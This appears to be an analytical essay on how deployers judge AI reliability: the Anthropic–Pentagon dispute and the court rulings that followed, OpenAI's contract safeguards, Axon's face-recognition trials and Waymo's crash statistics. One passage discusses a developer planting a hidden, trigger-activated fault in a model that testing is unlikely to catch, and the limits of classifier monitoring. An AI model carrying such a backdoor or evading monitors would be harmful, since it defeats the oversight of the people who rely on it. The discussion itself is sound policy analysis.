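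The Department's second argument is about who has the authority to decide. A president answers to voters, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, whereas a company's chief executive answers to a board and investors. Officials also know things that a supplier does not, such as what the enemy will probably do if a commander waits for better information. They may decide that using a weapon with a known error rate is better than leaving a unit undefended, and a country expects its government to make that kind of choice. If every software supplier added its own limits, an army with twelve suppliers would have to follow twelve private policies.

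Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

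Amodei conceded that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed about what that required of Anthropic. The government's authority to accept a risk does not by itself oblige a particular company to supply the technology, and Anthropic had offered to leave in an orderly way. But replacing a model used throughout classified networks takes months, so commanders would not immediately have a working alternative.

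The Department also tests models itself. Before the Department approves a new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with reference results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Because the Department knows the intended missions and Anthropic cannot see any of the Department's prompts, the Department has good reason to trust its own results over a developer's general warning. But Judge Lin's order reports no test of Claude controlling a weapon. Neither side in the dispute gave a targeting error rate to support its claims about reliability.

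In court the Department argued that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future model and that testing might not detect it. This is in tension with the Department's confidence in its own tests, although the two positions are compatible, because someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, while accidental errors are easier to find. But the Department needs its tests to find rare failures of both kinds. If they can miss a planted refusal, they can probably also miss a targeting error that appears once in 10,000 attacks.

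### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Department, rather than the developer, decide whether a lawful use is safe enough. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not distinguish them from fighters, but it sets no maximum error rate for a targeting system. More specific requirements come from the Department's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last reissued in January 2023.

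The Department must put an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon through rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing before deploying it. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A drone might meet a specification to recognise tanks in clear weather but be useless to troops who need it to work in snow. Testing in realistic conditions is meant to reveal such problems before the weapon is used in battle.

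The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon find and attack whatever matches. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

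The directive addresses part of Anthropic's objection, because it forbids the Department to let an untested chatbot control a missile. But it leaves officials to decide how often a weapon may fail and still count as performing "as intended", and whether to compare it with soldiers, an older weapon or a fixed limit. The Department can also change the directive without asking Congress. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" therefore has to trust both the officials who will apply the directive and those who may later rewrite it.

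### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February and published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its "red lines" include the two uses that Anthropic had refused, one of which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract itself prohibits less. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols, and bars its use "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also refers to the testing requirement in Directive 3000.09.

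The contract's specific restriction does not apply to a weapon if neither law nor policy requires human control over it. Such weapons may well exist, because the directive describes human judgement so loosely. The word "independently" narrows the restriction further. An officer who approves a model's targets every few seconds may add little judgement of his own, but the Department could argue that the model is not directing the weapon independently.

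OpenAI writes that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its terms. This is clear for the testing requirement, which cites the directive by date. The published restriction on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so it would be more open to dispute if the Department rewrote its policy. Even if the directive never changes, it does not require a person to approve every target.

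OpenAI relies on more than this wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on the weapons themselves. It runs and updates its own safeguards, including programs called classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It plans to have security-cleared engineers help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers involved. On 2 March it added explicit language against domestic surveillance and said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

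According to OpenAI, a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", with the model running on the weapon or on other equipment in the field. That is true of many weapons. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot receive instructions from a distant data centre, and a missile defence system may not have time to wait for them.

But on Amodei's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if no human takes part in selecting and engaging targets, wherever the computer is located. A slow drone with a working satellite link could send pictures to a model in a data centre, receive a target in reply and attack it. Alternatively, the model could choose targets before take-off and simple software on board could carry out the attacks. Neither arrangement requires OpenAI to install its model on the aircraft. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule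 them all out, and OpenAI's announcement contains no technical analysis to support its stronger claim.

The cloud may help more by keeping the developer's safeguards in place. Anthropic could not see prompts to Claude Gov or change the model after delivery, so its broader prohibition depended on the Department complying with it. In the cloud, OpenAI can run classifiers on requests and update those classifiers as it learns. A request to find vehicles in an aerial photograph could come from a mapmaker, a rescue team or someone choosing targets, and a classifier may not have the information to tell them apart, though cleared staff might. OpenAI does not state how many staff it will send, what they will see or whether they can stop a request.

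Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news outlet The Information published. He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Department had broken with his company, so the memo is weak evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's contract prohibited more, but OpenAI had better means of detecting a breach.

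The contract's specific restriction would not forbid the Department from connecting OpenAI's cloud service to a weapon that it had built and properly tested, and for which policy required no human control. OpenAI therefore could not terminate the contract for a breach of that restriction. Its remaining protection would be to set its own safeguards to block the requests. That would deny a commander a lawful use, which was the Department's complaint about Anthropic. If OpenAI did not block the requests, its public red line would not have prevented the use.

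### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because, under US law, challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its demands, so neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets.

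On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and in her view being stubborn in negotiations does not make a supplier an adversary.

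The Department had also abandoned its main factual claim, made in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department tests before approving. The government then argued that the real danger was a future model that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Judge Lin noted that many suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

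The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. She also said officials' continuing interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

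In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

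The statute in this case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" imply a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed and held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions", but he considered the effect on the product decisive.

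The majority gave weight to Claude's past refusals and to Anthropic's ability to enforce its policy through training. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that the company trained Claude and could supply updated versions. The majority did not need to believe that Anthropic could access a deployed model. In Judge Lin's order, by contrast, the usage limits for military customers existed only in the contract. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract on a model already in use but could train the next one to refuse more requests.

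In court, the model's unpredictability also helped the government justify excluding Claude. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used the same unpredictability to justify a narrower limit, keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

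The difference between the statutes explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also concluded that Anthropic had received sufficient notice. The officials' own words better support Judge Lin's finding on motive, though the contract dispute was plainly real.

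The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent is probably missing a "not". It reports her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, but the passages MeriTalk quotes from the dissent suggest the opposite. Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, and she did not agree that Congress "had in mind" such a scenario. In her view, Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to catch a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

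Henderson's worry applies to other developers too. Developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse something, so under the majority's reading nearly every developer manipulates its product. OpenAI can update its safeguards while the Department is using its models, which gives it more continuing control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Department accepted that arrangement, so the supplier's control cannot have been its only objection. The statute does require the Secretary to find a significant risk and a need to act, and a court could reject a finding that lacks evidence. But a developer that refuses a lawful military use on safety grounds now has to consider that the refusal itself may count as evidence for such a finding.

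### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The company argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

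Former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions broad enough for the full court to settle (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which could apply to any supplier whose model has safety training.

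The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three is a small number on which to base a forecast. Unless the court changes the result, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on Department work, even though Judge Lin has struck down the wider ban.

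## Face recognition on police body cameras

Face recognition software compares a face with stored photographs and finds close matches. On a police officer's body camera, it could alert the officer to someone nearby who is wanted for murder, or misidentify a passer-by as that person. In 2019 few US laws banned this use. Axon, the leading US maker of body cameras, decided not to offer it, on the advice of an outside ethics board.

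### The decision of 2019

Axon's AI ethics board had eleven members, including technologists, lawyers and people with police experience. It could advise the company but not approve or veto a product. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) called face recognition "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". The board considered claims of 99% accuracy meaningless unless the seller specified the distance, the lighting and whether the camera was moving. It believed the software performed poorly in the conditions in which body cameras are used, but gave no measured error rate.

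On 27 June 2019, the day the report came out, Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made a narrower statement, ruling out the sale of face matching on body cameras "at this time" and citing ethical concerns and technical limits, as *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reported. Axon probably gave up little in the short term, because it had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product.

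### Which conditions a test can settle

The board wanted face recognition to be far more accurate and perform equally well across races, genders and other groups before it would consider whether the use could ever be justified. It also wanted evidence of a real benefit, and wanted each community to decide through an open, democratic process.

Before a test can show whether a system is accurate enough, someone has to decide which errors matter most and how many are acceptable. The board did not give a number. It explained that a developer can usually reduce false matches only by accepting more misses. When police are looking for a missing person with dementia, it may be reasonable to accept a few false matches to find them. But a false match with a "most wanted" list could lead an officer to approach an innocent person expecting violence.

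Tests can also compare error rates between groups if they include enough people from each. By the rule of three, verifying a false-match rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials per group with no false matches. The board asked for "something approaching parity", so someone still has to decide how large a difference is tolerable.

A trial has to compare face recognition with what police do now to show a benefit. The board considered whether police could use it to identify drivers who had left their licences at home, which might save those drivers a trip to the police station. But the board did not know how often police took drivers in for that reason, so it could not tell how much the technology would help.

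Accuracy tests cannot show whether the condition of public consent has been met. For example, a community might have to choose between searching mugshots and driving-licence photographs. A mugshot database is smaller but reproduces past inequalities in arrests, while licence photographs spread the burden of being searched more evenly but expose far more people to it.

Some civil-rights groups rejected the technology regardless of its accuracy. In a letter to the board, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), they called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical.

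### The evidence on unequal errors

Six months after the board's report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NISTIR 8280, a study of demographic differences in face recognition accuracy. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The researchers counted false positives, where the software matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

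When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms made the most false matches among people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and the fewest among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China made few false matches among East Asian faces. False-negative rates varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

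Checking a face against a watch list requires a one-to-many search, in which the software compares the face with every photograph on the list. The NIST researchers found higher false-positive rates for African American women in these searches, but a few algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. A police force would therefore need results for the algorithm it planned to use. It would also need a test on body-camera footage, since none of NIST's images came from surveillance video.

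Those figures describe software submitted by 2019. NIST has continued to test new versions, and Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) reports results from 3 July 2026. Idemia's latest algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate of misses in searches of 12 million mugshots, at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people outside the database return a false match. It also ranked fourth when the search image was a profile photograph and the database held frontal mugshots. These rankings do not show whether errors still fall more heavily on some groups. They also may not hold for body-camera footage, because police take mugshots of people standing still in good light.

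Other companies restricted police use of face recognition at about the same time as Axon. In April 2019 Microsoft's president said it had refused a California police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and on their body cameras. He expected that software trained mainly on pictures of white men would lead police to question innocent women and people from minorities more often. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using its face recognition service for a year, saying it hoped Congress would pass suitable rules. In 2021 it extended the moratorium until further notice. More accurate software could resolve Microsoft's objection, but Amazon was waiting for legislation.

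### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when very few of the people it scans are on the watch list. Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people, of whom two are wanted. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the others and recognises a wanted person 90% of the time:

false alerts = 9,998 × 0.001 ≈ 10

true alerts = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

About 85% of the alerts would point to the wrong person, even though the software ignored 99.9% of the people who were not wanted. If 100 of the 10,000 were wanted, the same software would produce 90 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

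Human review helps, but it may not remove the problem. A reviewer who rejected eight of the ten false alerts and kept every true one would still pass on two false alerts for every 1.8 true ones. A stricter setting might reduce the false-match rate to 0.01% but recognise only 70% of wanted people, giving the police about one false alert and 1.4 true ones.

Unequal error rates can also concentrate false alerts on a small part of the population. If a tenth of the people scanned belong to a group with ten times the false-match rate of everyone else, that group will account for more than half of the false alerts. The overall false-match rate could still be 0.1%, so a report that gave only the average would not show the disparity.

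EIN Presswire's *AI Is Transforming Frontline Policing Across the UK* (2026), a press release about the face recognition company Corsight AI, states that guidance from the UK's College of Policing discusses a false-positive rate of about one per 1,000 faces (0.1%) as acceptable. The release also reports that Essex Police scanned more than 353,000 faces with Corsight's software and recorded no false positives.

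If the assumptions of the rule of three hold, the Essex result would put the upper bound on the false-match rate below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the example would produce almost no false alerts. But Corsight has an interest in the result, and the figures come from fixed cameras. They also do not show how many wanted people the software missed, or whether it missed some groups more often than others.

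### Axon's trial in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon's cameras. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers were to use it for the rest of the month. The software ran whenever their cameras were actively recording but did not alert them to matches. Specially trained officers checked possible matches later. The police planned to delete the still images used for recognition after the trial and keep the original video under their usual rules.

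According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, one watch list had 6,341 people whom police had marked with cautions such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk", and the other had 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. About nine in ten entries were therefore on the caution list, and a match to that list would not by itself give an officer grounds for an arrest. It would mainly warn the officer to be careful, which could help if the match was correct but make the encounter more dangerous if it was false.

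A longer list also makes a false match more likely. If each comparison is independent and has a small probability *f* of a false match, a search of *N* photographs has a false-match probability of about *Nf*. To keep that probability at 0.1%, the software could make only about one false match in 7 million comparisons with a list of 7,065 entries, or one in 50,000 with a "most wanted" list of 50 people. A police force that adds names therefore needs a better algorithm or a stricter setting to avoid more false alerts.

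Axon's chief executive wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that the company was returning to face recognition because the technology had become significantly more accurate, oversight was clearer and police wanted it to help find missing people and dangerous fugitives. Axon chose Edmonton partly because its police already had experience with face recognition. They use software from NEC to search mugshots during investigations, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*.

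Smith promised human review of every match and a setting that would accept some misses to keep false matches extremely rare. He did not give a maximum rate for either kind of error. That setting follows the board's advice for enforcement, but it is riskier when the purpose is to protect officers, because an officer who comes to rely on alerts may be less careful around a dangerous person the software has missed.

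Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's ethics board, had resigned with seven other members in 2022 over plans for a drone carrying a Taser. He told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he thought neither police agencies nor vendors should make the decision alone.

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went into use. She said the police needed her approval before starting, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said they only had to submit the assessment. In April 2026 she was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), which cited the broadcaster CBC. Documents that CBC obtained had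 raised privacy concerns, partly because their wording might allow the police to share sensitive data.

The trial's legality is also disputed. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that it had no legal basis, but Ben Henderson, chair of the Edmonton Police Commission, disagrees. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

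CBC's documents also identified Corsight as the supplier of the face recognition model, which Axon had declined to name. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial by three weeks, into January. The outage is evidence of a reliability problem but does not show how often the software misidentified people. In April 2026 Henderson still expected the police to report on the trial before taking further action.

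### Whether Axon had met the conditions

The case for Axon is that the board's conditions applied to deployment, and a company cannot learn how software performs on body cameras without trying it on them. Officers in the trial received no alerts, so a false match could not directly lead them to stop or search anyone. This is a good argument for testing before the accuracy condition is met, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about privacy, because the cameras scanned members of the public whether or not an officer saw the result.

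Smith's claim that accuracy has improved is plausible, but his post contains no error rates for body cameras. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can make face recognition less accurate, particularly for darker-skinned people. Edmonton's police limited the trial to daylight, so a good result would not show that the software was safe at night, and the trial could understate the difference in accuracy between groups.

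Reviewers in the silent trial could check the matches the software reported, but they might not notice a listed person it had failed to match. Because officers saw no alerts, the trial could not show whether alerts made them safer or improved their decisions. It therefore could not provide the evidence of benefit the board had asked for, although it might show whether a later trial was worth running.

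It is more debatable whether the trial met the condition of public consent. The Edmonton Police Commission provided some outside scrutiny when it reviewed the project in September 2025. It had no objection, because the project was only a test to collect data. But Axon and the police announced the trial only a day before it began, which left the public little chance to object. Smith cited surveys in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74% thought it could help solve crimes more quickly. But people who believe both can still oppose face scanning by body cameras, and a survey of Americans doesn't show that people in Edmonton consented.

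Smith also described Axon's test differently from the board's conditions, writing that the benefits must outweigh the costs and risks. Under that test, a large enough benefit could justify a system that makes more mistakes about some groups, whereas the board treated such disparities as a reason to keep the product off the market. Axon could have tested the accuracy and equality conditions first on volunteers who agreed to be put on a photo watch list and walk past officers by day and night. Because the testers would know who was on the list, they could also have counted the people the software missed.

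## Taxis without drivers

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US service. It now has years of crash records, whereas Axon's ethics board had no measured error rate when it rejected face recognition in 2019. But Waymo could only collect those records by putting cars on the road, so it had to judge the cars safe enough before most of the records existed.

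### What US law requires

The federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate who may drive them. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale, and the standards include no test of how well software drives. A company may need an exemption if it removes the steering wheel, but usually not if it only adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary car. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on sale, by investigating defects and requiring recalls. Since 2021 it has also required operators to report crashes, including many minor ones.

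States differ in what they require before a company can run driverless taxis. In California a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. California's 2018 deployment rules required the company to define where and when its cars could drive, carry $5 million of insurance and plan for encounters with police and firefighters. It also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. Texas at first required little more than insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic law. In 2025 it passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial services, but the company itself still vouches for what its vehicles can do.

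None of these rules sets a maximum crash rate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that European and United Nations rules go a little further by taking human driving performance as the baseline, though the UN rule does not tie that baseline to the conditions in which a particular system will drive. A US state's main power is to withdraw permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this power in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

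### Waymo's twelve criteria

The industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The definition accepts that some risk will remain, so somebody has to decide how much is reasonable. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues explain how their employer, Waymo, makes that decision. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company reviews its cars against twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a completely new area or introduces a new vehicle.

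| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have identified the hazards in the equipment, the driving and the service, and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each engineering requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
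| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars stop wrongly, get stranded or hold up traffic |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
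| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks above "very low" within a set time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend some or all of them |

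Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van. To test collision avoidance, Waymo can simulate the scene with its own software and with a reference driver it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It compares whether each would hit the child and how badly. It then groups many similar scenes and sets a minimum passing score for each group. To predict collision risk, Waymo also estimates how many such crashes would happen per million miles, using real collisions, near misses and simulations of what might have happened. In the high-severity review, it considers whether its engineers had anticipated this kind of scene. If they keep discovering new dangerous scenes, they have probably missed many others.

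Some of the criteria assess the engineers' work more than the car's driving. The system safety criterion, for instance, depends partly on whether staff have completed every planned analysis. This check is useful because no road test can cover every component failure, but a team can analyze every hazard on its list and still have left one off.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer to other Waymo papers for some of the targets. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo tests, which is more than Anthropic disclosed about autonomous weapons, but they usually can't see what result would stop a release.

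### Who approves a release

Each testing method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a release that narrowly misses it.

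The board weighs the twelve scores together rather than adding them up, in what Favarò and colleagues call a "qualitative aggregation" of the remaining risk. No criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release, and they report that this has happened. A separate team writes the safety case for this process, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. But the people who approve the release all work for the company whose growth depends on it.

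The board can attach conditions to its approval. It might rule out driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a city where the weather is less familiar, or send new software to a small part of the fleet first.

### RAND's 275 million miles

A simpler approach would be to drive test cars until their record showed they were safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is treated as a trial, then by the rule of three, test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

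The easiest version of the test assumes that nobody dies in 275 million miles. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to have three deaths over that distance, so they would pass only 5% of the time. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer.

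The human death rate has also changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its Waymo Safety Impact page, but Waymo has not passed RAND's test because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

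RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With even one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, higher than either human figure. The national figures also include rural highways and motorcycles, so they are a poor match for taxis on city streets. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

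### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a tester can estimate their rate sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless car matches that rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% probability would take 161 million miles, a distance Waymo has driven.

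Whether fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths depends on what causes each. Waymo points out that its cars are designed not to speed, that they have no driver who could be drunk or distracted, and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts. Those are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. But a low injury rate would not rule out a rare software fault that seldom causes minor injuries but can kill several people at once.

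Simulation can test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because the original crashes involved human drivers, reconstructing them can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

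Other simulators generate ordinary traffic and run until something goes wrong. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 runs with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers gave it perfect information about its surroundings, so none of the crashes came from perception errors. A simulator can show convincingly that a system is bad, but it can show that one is good enough only if it reproduces rare events at the right frequency, which its designers may not know.

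A staged release tests new software on real streets while limiting the damage. Waymo's cars have averaged 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over a million miles, a new release as safe as the old one would have about a 0.5% chance of four or more injury crashes, while one only as safe as the average human driver would have about a 50% chance. Waymo might notice a serious decline within a million miles, but it could easily miss one, and it would learn almost nothing about deaths. Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot studies, but a pilot exposes passengers and pedestrians to a risk the company has not yet measured.

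### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest results cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
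| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The intervals here come from a standard Poisson calculation on the crash counts implied by the published percentages, which treats the human rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wider because it is based on only 3 crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers, but even its less favourable end is a large improvement. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

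To build the baseline, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. A national average would hide most of the difference between cities. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67.

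The researchers count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if the researchers counted the human drivers' collision as one crash.

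Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its own cars.

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. The crash list comes from reports that federal regulators require, which limits the company's freedom to leave out bad crashes.

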